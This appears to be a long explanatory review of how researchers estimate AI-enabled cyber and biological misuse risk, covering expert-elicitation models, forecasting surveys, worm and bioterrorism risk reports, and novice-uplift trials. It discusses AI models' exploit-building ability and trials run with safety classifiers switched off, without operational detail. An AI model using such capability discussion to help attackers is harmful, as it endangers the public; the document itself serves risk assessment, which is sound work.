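The model links the nodes through a shared score. An AI model that is unusually good at breaking in is probably also good at gaining administrator rights, so a higher score raises the estimates for both. Once the modeller has fixed the score, however, the simulation treats one expert's nodes as independent, apart from the condition on the previous step.

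A shared score links the nodes well only if the relevant abilities improve together. In the workshop, some experts doubted this for ransom negotiation, whose probability was among those the panel disagreed on most. They argued that older AI models got most of their abilities from general text, so models that were better at coding were usually better at negotiating too. Newer training, they said, concentrates on technical tasks and can improve coding without much change in negotiation.

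Another problem is that groups differ. One argument in the workshop was that AI would mostly help the weaker groups, which may carry out few of the attacks. (Eight sellers of stolen access account for 80% of listings, and ransomware may be similarly concentrated.) Suppose nine weak groups make 100 attempts each and succeed 5% of the time, while one strong group makes 1,100 attempts and succeeds 14% of the time. If AI doubles the weak groups' success rate and doesn't help the strong one, the average group's success rate rises by 76%, but the number of successful attacks rises by only 23%. An expert who pictures a typical group will therefore overestimate the effect on damage. The question should be about a typical attempt.

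### From ranges to a distribution of damage

The experts' ranges have to become probability distributions before a program can combine them. Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each probability, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. For quantities, they fit a PERT distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its mean is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

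The mean can be far from the most likely value. For the baseline number of groups, a minimum of zero and a maximum of 70 would put about 5% of the distribution above 40, the top of the team's range. The most likely value is ten, but the mean is 18. Using 18 groups instead of ten would raise the estimate of annual ransoms from $6 million to about $11 million.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every node from one expert's distributions for the chosen benchmark scores and calculates the damage. The average over many runs is the expected annual damage, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

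Keeping each expert's answers together raises the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies each of five nodes by 1.5 and another thinks it changes nothing. Their totals are 7.6 and 1 times the baseline, which average 4.3. Picking an expert at random for each node would give an average of 3.1, because the high answers would rarely coincide. Keeping the answers together is better if the experts differ in their general views of AI, since someone who is right about one node is then more likely to be right about the others.

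The method handles extreme losses less well. A PERT distribution excludes any value above its maximum, but a cyberattack can occasionally cost an enormous amount. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such cases separately in future, since experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

### Where the experts disagreed

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested whether the experts' ranges reflected this by calculating, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

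The low scorers may be overconfident when they disagree with the group, or too cautious when they agree with it. But the score measures consistency, not accuracy. An expert who knew something the others didn't would be right to give a narrow range far from the average, but would still get a low score.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because two experts can differ by at most 100 percentage points on a probability but by any amount on the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

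With a baseline of about 10%, AI can increase the rate of technical success at most tenfold. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the cost have no such limit, so a very large estimate of total damage has to come mainly from those nodes, on which the experts agreed least. Their disagreement about the number of attempts was more about motives than technology. AI could take over the slowest work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but some experts doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

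Two sets of answers stood out. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the stated baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of one node. The expert may have been tired after dozens of similar questions, but someone who thinks that node doesn't depend on AI should also give the same answer at every level.

Estimates rose faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the nodes it was paired with, or that the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. The difference may also come from the nodes, since the team paired Cybench with ransom payments, which AI may affect less. To separate these explanations, the team would have to ask about the same node using both benchmarks.

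### From the baseline to a saturated benchmark

The team compared three cases: the baseline, the best AI agents of late 2025, and a hypothetical model that solves the hardest task the experts saw from each benchmark. In the human experts' ransomware model, expected damage and its uncertainty both rose from each case to the next. In both cases with AI, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high estimates must account for much of the average.

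The main obstacles for attackers also changed. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network, but with late-2025 AI the order was reversed. Getting in was the second-biggest obstacle with and without late-2025 AI, and became less important with the hypothetical model. A defender could use such results to decide which stage to protect, but the ranking without AI is fragile. The baseline best guesses, 70% for administrator rights and 65% for spreading, imply the opposite order, so the ranking probably depends on the shape of the fitted distributions.

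For the other eight attack models, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37.

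The table shows how late-2025 AI changed the results relative to the baseline.

| Attack model | Attackers | Total risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments by phishing | One amateur | Higher (largest rise) | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 1–3 people | Higher | Not higher |
| Stealing and selling login details | 1–3 people | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | About 10 professionals | Higher | Higher |
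| Ransomware, smaller companies | About 10 people | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | About 10 people | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading state-level hackers | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading state-level hackers | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A top state's best unit | Lower | Not higher |

With the hypothetical model, total risk was considerably higher still. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. To see which factors mattered most, the team divided each increase among them using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit for a joint result. When factors multiply, a factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the earlier invented example, malware success rose by a factor of 1.4 and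 the number of groups by 1.25, so the total rose by a factor of 1.75. Malware success therefore accounts for 60% of the increase and the number of groups for 40%. No factor dominated across the nine models, although the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor.

The two falls in total risk are probably partly artificial. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, the baseline number of groups had a most likely value of ten and a mean of 18. A simulated expert who gave the same best guess of ten, with a range of five to 15, would lower the mean to ten and reduce the simulated damage by 45%. Having the same simulated experts estimate the baseline too would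 largely remove this effect.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. The problem with the ranges makes even some comparisons unreliable. SaferAI hasn't yet checked the models against real incidents. Its methodology describes one way to do so, which is to compare a prediction, such as a tenfold rise in damage, with yearly figures for actual losses.

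### Narrow questions or one direct question

In the comments on SaferAI's post, a critic named Fabien asked whether all this work gives a better answer than describing a new AI model to the experts and asking them directly for the annual damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts a direct question of this kind. Fabien expected the direct answer to be more accurate, particularly when experts know more about a model than its benchmark scores. He thought the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, revealed little about its likely impact.

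Fabien's main objection was that the multiplication leaves out how people respond. The number of attacks could soar if they become very profitable, and companies will improve their defences if they lose too much money. An expert asked to estimate total damage can take both into account, and Fabien was happy for experts to build their own models to explain their answers.

A simple example shows how much such links can matter. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 successful attacks next year, with equal probability, and each will cost either $100,000 or $300,000, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the expected damage is $40 million. It rises to $50 million if more attacks always come with higher costs, because profits attract attackers, and falls to $30 million if more attacks always come with lower costs, because companies have prepared for them.

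Jakub Krys, replying for SaferAI, agreed that the model lacks these links. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions so that their values are correlated, could add them, but experts would have to estimate its parameters too, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. Krys still preferred narrow questions, which experts had told the team were easier to think about. Experts often interpreted even these differently, and with a single broad question, each might picture a different future without anyone noticing. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, unlike a single total.

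SaferAI also cites nuclear power as a precedent. A 1975 study of US reactors divided possible accidents into steps in much the same way. It was heavily criticised, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. Yet the study had identified seemingly minor events as major sources of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. Fabien thought the comparison weak because the modelling contributes much more in the nuclear case. Jackson and colleagues, including Krys, acknowledge the important difference that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system.

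Krys had also said that experts reach agreement more easily on narrow questions. Fabien considered this a bad reason to prefer them, because experts who agree about every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Krys answered that the experts may only seem to disagree about the total because they have different scenarios in mind. Both explanations are possible. If everyone were given the same detailed scenario, the disagreement should shrink if Krys is right and remain if Fabien is.

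Fabien was more concerned about factors that could each change the total dramatically. Governments might intervene, AI might make new kinds of attack possible, or defenders might use it to find their own flaws before attackers do. Precise answers to narrow questions are little help if the model leaves out one of these factors. Krys said the model's biggest drawback was probably that it is static, but wasn't confident that experts answering a direct question would handle these effects any better.

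The experts estimated the number of groups and attempts separately at each score, so they could allow for higher profits attracting criminals, and in the workshop they discussed whether new groups would enter the market. However, the model keeps defences fixed, so its totals are too high if companies adapt quickly. It also leaves out new kinds of attack, which makes the totals too low.

Krys cited the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which refers to three studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that dividing up a question improves the answer. Krys added that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. They support asking narrow questions, but they can't show that this formula combines the answers correctly.

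The case for dividing a question into parts also depends on errors cancelling out. The ransom part of the model multiplies nine numbers. Suppose each is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.4 if the errors go in random directions, but by a factor of 38 if they all go in the same direction. Errors in the same direction are quite likely here, because each expert infers every node from the same few tasks. A direct estimate would be better whenever experts can judge the total to within a factor of three, but nobody has shown that they can.

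SaferAI hopes to use both methods in future and to check the detailed model against the direct estimates. It could easily start with the existing panel by showing each expert the total that their answers imply and asking whether they believe it. Those who don't could then say which number they would change, or what is missing from the model.

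## Asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe

SaferAI's experts supplied dozens of small estimates, and a formula combined them. The alternative, which Fabien preferred, is to describe what an AI model can do and ask experts to estimate the final harm directly. In the largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They asked for an unconditional forecast and for forecasts under thirteen scenarios about what large language models could do in early 2026.

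The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments but didn't necessarily know about viruses.

The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It rose by a similar amount in some of the other scenarios, and the superforecasters gave much the same answers.

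### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test asks about laboratory methods and about what to do when an experiment with viruses goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of a new AI model, reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Troubleshooting is worth testing because written laboratory instructions often need adjusting by trial and error. But a high score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, not that a person using it could carry out an attack. That person would still have to physically carry out the advice, obtain the materials and avoid the police.

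The choice of human comparison also matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an expert baseline of about 22% on the test and a score of about 30% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Williams and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring AI to match the best team. If they had used the expert baseline, the condition would have been met much sooner.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and the median expert estimate was 1.25%. This is lower than the 1.5% estimate for the test result, which is surprising because making a live virus is far closer to an attack than answering questions about one. The gap is small and may be noise. Experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that the model would be good at many other things, as one expert did with the Unbreakable puzzle in the malware pilot. Or they may have interpreted both conditions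 as "AI is now very good at biology", in which case their answers reflect their general view of AI more than the particular results.

The fivefold rise may also understate the difference the experts had in mind, because the unconditional 0.3%, like Swift Centre's ransomware forecast, already includes the chance that the condition comes true. Suppose an expert gave both median answers and thought a match by early 2026 was 10% likely. For the answers to be consistent, the risk without a match has to be about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The risk with a match is then about nine times the risk without one. The answers would be inconsistent if the expert thought a match was more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

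### After the condition came true

Most respondents expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI models with the human teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team in April 2025. Models had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

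From this, Williams and colleagues concluded that experts were underestimating what current models could do. They also stressed that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies adopted measures against jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In its summary of the study, the institute doesn't claim that the risk had therefore risen to 1.5%.

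That restraint is right. An expert who said 0.3% has to reconsider, because that forecast treated the match as unlikely and it has now happened. But the new estimate needn't be 1.5%. Under the standard rule for updating, someone who learns *only* that a condition is true should adopt the probability they previously gave under that condition. In practice, people always learn something else too, including when the condition was met.

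Suppose an expert considers two explanations equally likely if a model passes in early 2026. The risk is 2.6% if the test requires the skills an attacker needs and 0.4% if it mostly rewards recall, so the expert's estimate is the average, 1.5%. A model then passes a year early, and the expert thinks such an early pass is 80% likely to be due to recall. The estimate falls to 0.84% (0.2 × 2.6% + 0.8 × 0.4%). This doesn't contradict the earlier answer, which was for a pass in early 2026.

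The early pass could just as reasonably raise the estimate above 1.5%. It suggests that AI is progressing faster than expected and that the models available in 2028 will be stronger than the expert had imagined. Attackers will also have had an extra year to learn to use them, although governments and DNA companies will have had an extra year to respond. Some experts may also think harder about a result that has happened than about one of thirteen hypothetical ones, and decide that their first answer was wrong.

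Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an example of forecasters changing their minds in this way. After seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI help, most slightly lowered their estimates for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the risk would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If that happens, the institute can ask the same people again and see whether their estimates double. The comparison would still need care, because the forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts, and it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the trial.

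Asking the original panel again takes little effort compared with recruiting it. Modellers could also ask in advance for estimates at two or three dates, for example "if a model passes in 2025" and "if a model passes in 2030". Comparing the answers would show how much each expert's estimate depends on the date.

### Conditions about people instead of tests

Some conditions are too broad for an evaluator to check before a model's release. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Those figures may help a government think about the pace of AI development, but a company can't test whether its new model puts the world in the rapid scenario.

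The research organisation GovAI has published two reports with conditions that lie between a broad scenario and a test score. Each condition is a finding about what people can do with AI that a study could establish. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The condition is met if a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI also helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

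Righetti then estimated how the condition would change the numbers in a simple risk model. These are the main ones:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
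| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The trial would measure only one of these changes, the rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates. Righetti had to judge how much AI would help the other two groups, and how many more people would attempt an attack once success became easier. A trial can't measure the increase in attempts, because its volunteers have no wish to attack anyone.

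The model also allows for attackers who get caught, and assumes that a fifth of the remaining attacks would grow into an epidemic. The resulting annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15% at the baseline and 1.0% with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% at the baseline and 0.6% with AI. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. Most of the uncertainty concerns things that affect both figures, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

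Righetti's central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The report values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's framework classes harm as severe. If AI also helped attackers identify dangerous viruses, the estimate would reach 50,000. These estimates are medians of heavily skewed distributions, and the upper limit in the main AI scenario is 305,000 deaths. The average, which a decision-maker would use for expected deaths, is therefore probably well above 14,000.

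Righetti's 1.0% and the 1.5% from Williams and colleagues concern different events, so they aren't directly comparable. Righetti counts smaller epidemics and leaves out those caused by states or larger groups.

### From a test score to a finding about people

Developers have scores on the Virology Capabilities Test for many models. To use Righetti's estimate, they would first need the probability that a model with a given score meets its condition. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model at the level of the best team would help STEM graduates as much as the condition requires, and a 60% chance that a model that does so can also help with satisfactory attack plans. The chance that the model meets both parts of the condition is then 30%. If the risk is 1.0% when the condition is met and stays at 0.15% otherwise, the overall risk is 0.41% (0.3 × 1.0% + 0.7 × 0.15%).

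The risk estimate depends heavily on the 30%. At 10%, the risk would be 0.24%, and at 80% it would be 0.83%. It is also too optimistic to assume that the risk otherwise stays at the baseline, since a model that helps in the laboratory but not with planning would presumably raise it somewhat.

When Williams and colleagues asked for the risk given a test result, each expert had to infer privately how much the result implied about real help in the laboratory. An expert who answered 1.5% may have thought that a high score almost guarantees such help, or that help is unlikely but would be disastrous. A trial measuring the help would change the estimate very differently in these two cases. Righetti's condition separates the judgement about whether the AI helps from the judgement about how much harm would follow, so researchers can replace the first with a measurement.

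### Worms

GovAI's second report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti, is about malware that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or locks data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two worst attacks of this kind, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had published in April of that year. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that such code is the hardest part of a worm to make. They call it an "elite exploit", meaning code that infects a machine without any action by the user, works remotely, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, and affects more than ten million systems.

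Respondents were to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit when each works alone and full time for three months. By default, they were also to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

The authors built a risk model and also put direct questions to a small panel, with eight experts and 13 superforecasters in its first round. In the model, they multiplied each type of attacker's ability by its willingness, combined the results into a probability of attack, and multiplied by the damage. Meeting the condition added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The direct questions gave these medians for 2026:

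| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if the condition is met | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the condition is met | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The condition multiplies the estimated risk by between 3 and 4.5 for every group and question. The dollar estimates vary much more. From the experts' 12%, Halstead and Righetti calculate an expected baseline loss of about $2.4 billion a year from the first large attack. When they asked about all worms, the experts' baseline was six times as high, and the superforecasters' was about ten times as high. Smaller attacks can't explain this gap, because a few huge attacks should cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti consider the higher baselines implausible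 and give them less weight.

Very unlikely outcomes can greatly affect totals for expected damage. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1% to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage, and few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.02%. Respondents could adjust the totals calculated from their answers, but the median totals stayed high.

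The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its sources, especially how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level groups were. This is contrary to Krys's view that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The agreement on the total may therefore be partly luck, with a higher estimate for states from one of the three offsetting a higher estimate for criminals from another.

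The median respondents expected AI to meet the condition around 2030 or later. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also built an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that met every part of the definition except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

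Halstead and Righetti don't think this meets their condition, mainly because Anthropic hadn't publicly released a version without strong safeguards, though they can't rule out that such a version would meet it. Anthropic's own specialists also obtained the test results with very large computing budgets, so the number of exploits they found doesn't show what share of moderately skilled hackers could do the same in three months. Measuring that share would require recruiting such hackers and testing them.

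### Success rates set by the modellers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (July 2026), converts a test result into a dollar figure without consulting a panel. The authors wanted a common measure for comparing AI companies' safety thresholds, and they set most of the numbers themselves. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume that there are 50,000 attempts a year and that public access to Mythos Preview would add 10%. They set the success rate of the 5,000 extra attempts at 60% because the model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in six of ten tries. At $4 million per success, the added damage is $12 billion a year. Similar calculations for nine other kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion.

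The authors acknowledge that completing a simulated attack isn't the same as succeeding against a real company. They also calculated a success rate of 8.4%, a seventh of the other figure, by multiplying the probabilities for each step from SaferAI's ransomware model. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would reduce the contribution of the two kinds of attack that depend on this rate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

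The test result has little effect on the total. The total is $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which the authors credit with completing the simulation in two of ten attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes it. Most of the damage is from phishing, simple malware, fraud and ransomware against smaller firms, where they assume that AI adds 10% to 20% more attacks with a somewhat higher success rate. The large total therefore follows mainly from those assumptions.

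The authors compare the $67.9 billion with the $1 billion in a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The law's figure is for damage from a single incident, whereas their total is the sum of many mostly small crimes over a year. They accept this mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders. If defenders cancelled all the added damage from less skilled attackers, $18.25 billion would remain. With the 8.4% success rate as well, about $2.8 billion would remain, still above $1 billion.

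However, every figure also scales with Anterola and colleagues' starting estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the $2.8 billion becomes about $550 million. Their claim that public access exceeds the benchmark across the whole range holds if only the starting estimate varies, but not if all three assumptions change together. They therefore base their proposed threshold on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the attack is distinguishable from zero, because no model before 2026 had completed it.

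For biological weapons, they give no estimate of harm. They found no test that covers every stage of an attack, can still distinguish between the best models and is widely accepted. They also would not use expert-level performance on the Virology Capabilities Test to trigger new safeguards, because models have already reached it. They would instead look for evidence that AI helps with the stages where attackers are most likely to fail, such as acquiring materials and preparing and delivering the agent.

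## Whether experts can infer real-world help to attackers from test results

An expert who estimates the probability of harm from a test score makes three inferences. The first is that the score reflects a general ability, so that a model that answers virology questions can also solve problems that weren't on the test. The second is that this ability helps the person using the model, who may still ask the wrong question, overlook an error in the answer or contaminate the sample. The third is that the person's improved work makes a completed attack more likely, though that also depends on motive, materials and police intervention.

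Written out, this extends the earlier average over ability levels:

P(harm | score) = sum over all levels of ability and performance of P(ability | score) × P(performance | ability) × P(harm | performance)

Suppose an expert thinks a certain score means an 80% chance that the model is really capable, and that novices succeed at a dangerous task 30% of the time with a capable model and 5% of the time otherwise. The expected success rate is 25%. If novices with a capable model actually succeed only 10% of the time, the expected rate is 9%, and an expert who judged everything else correctly has overstated novices' success almost threefold. A single estimate of the risk of an epidemic wouldn't show which judgment was wrong.

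Researchers can check the inferences separately. They can give the model new test problems to see whether its score reflects a general ability, and run a trial with volunteers to see whether that ability helps people. Checking the step from performance to harm would require a record of attacks, and almost none exists for biological weapons.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the most direct test of whether a capable model makes its users more capable. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other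 76 to use only the internet.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA into small rings called plasmids, and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Together they model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

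Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people had succeeded with models and two fewer without, the ratio would have been about 2.

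Nine successes are still enough to rule out some large effects. A standard calculation from these counts puts the difference between the groups between ten percentage points in favour of the internet group and seven in favour of the model group. Righetti's condition for bioterrorism risk in the GovAI report was a ten-point rise among STEM graduates, on a harder task than these. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't meet that condition, at least for beginners with eight weeks.

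The group with models did modestly better on the trial's other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

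Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate seems the best single summary of the trial. Language models probably increased success, but probably by less than a factor of three.

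Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. But participants also faced restrictions that made the work harder and that a patient attacker wouldn't face. They had only four hours of training in using language models, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help.

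### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. These are the median forecasts, along with the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit:

| | Forecasters | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
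| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumed by the trial's designers | – | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| **Result** | – | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the internet group but not for the group with models. If the true success rate without models were 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time. If the true rate with models were 27%, four or fewer among 77 would happen about once in a million trials. Even if the true rate were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, a result that low would happen less than 1% of the time.

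Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and virologists were furthest away, which suggests that knowing how to do the work doesn't make someone good at predicting how well beginners will do it. But the evidence for this ranking is weak. The difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with models had a p-value of 0.065, and the difference between the superforecasters' forecasts and those of the two expert groups combined had a p-value of 0.24. When the institute repeatedly resampled its forecasters, the order held in just over 75% of the samples.

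The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but their medians imply that models multiply the success rate by only 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A modeller who already has a good baseline needs the multiplier more than the success rate, and might have done better to ask the virologists. But a ratio of two group medians is a rough measure, and with only 17 virologists, their closer match could easily be chance.

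### How the result changed estimates of an outbreak

The institute had also asked for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, it told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute's summary says that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 40% of those who replied lowered theirs.

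Such a small change is reasonable if most of the risk doesn't come from novices. The forecasters' answers about hypothetical future trials fit this explanation. They gave a median outbreak risk of 0.3% if 5% of people with models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line, which would put the risk at about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. That would mean about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, trained scientists and states. If the risk had been proportional to novices' success, the forecast for a 25% success rate would have been 1.5% instead of 0.7%.

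The forecasters who best predicted the trial's results didn't see the danger very differently from the rest. Before the trial, the 15 most accurate gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, and the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. They mostly agreed about what novices can do in a laboratory, so their remaining disagreement must concern what happens outside it, which no trial of this kind can settle.

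### Why novices did so much better at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same period, found a much larger effect. It gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with language models as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with language models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

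On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. An expert on a forecasting panel who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that models give novices the skills of virologists.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of what participants had to do. Both studies used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. In the computer study, a novice could succeed by passing on the model's answer, so using such questions to measure how much models help people is close to testing the models again. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%.

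Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, so a correct answer from a model is not enough. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A novice also has to notice when the model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and assess the answers. Active Site found no sign of this in the cell task, but it had few experienced participants to compare with the beginners.

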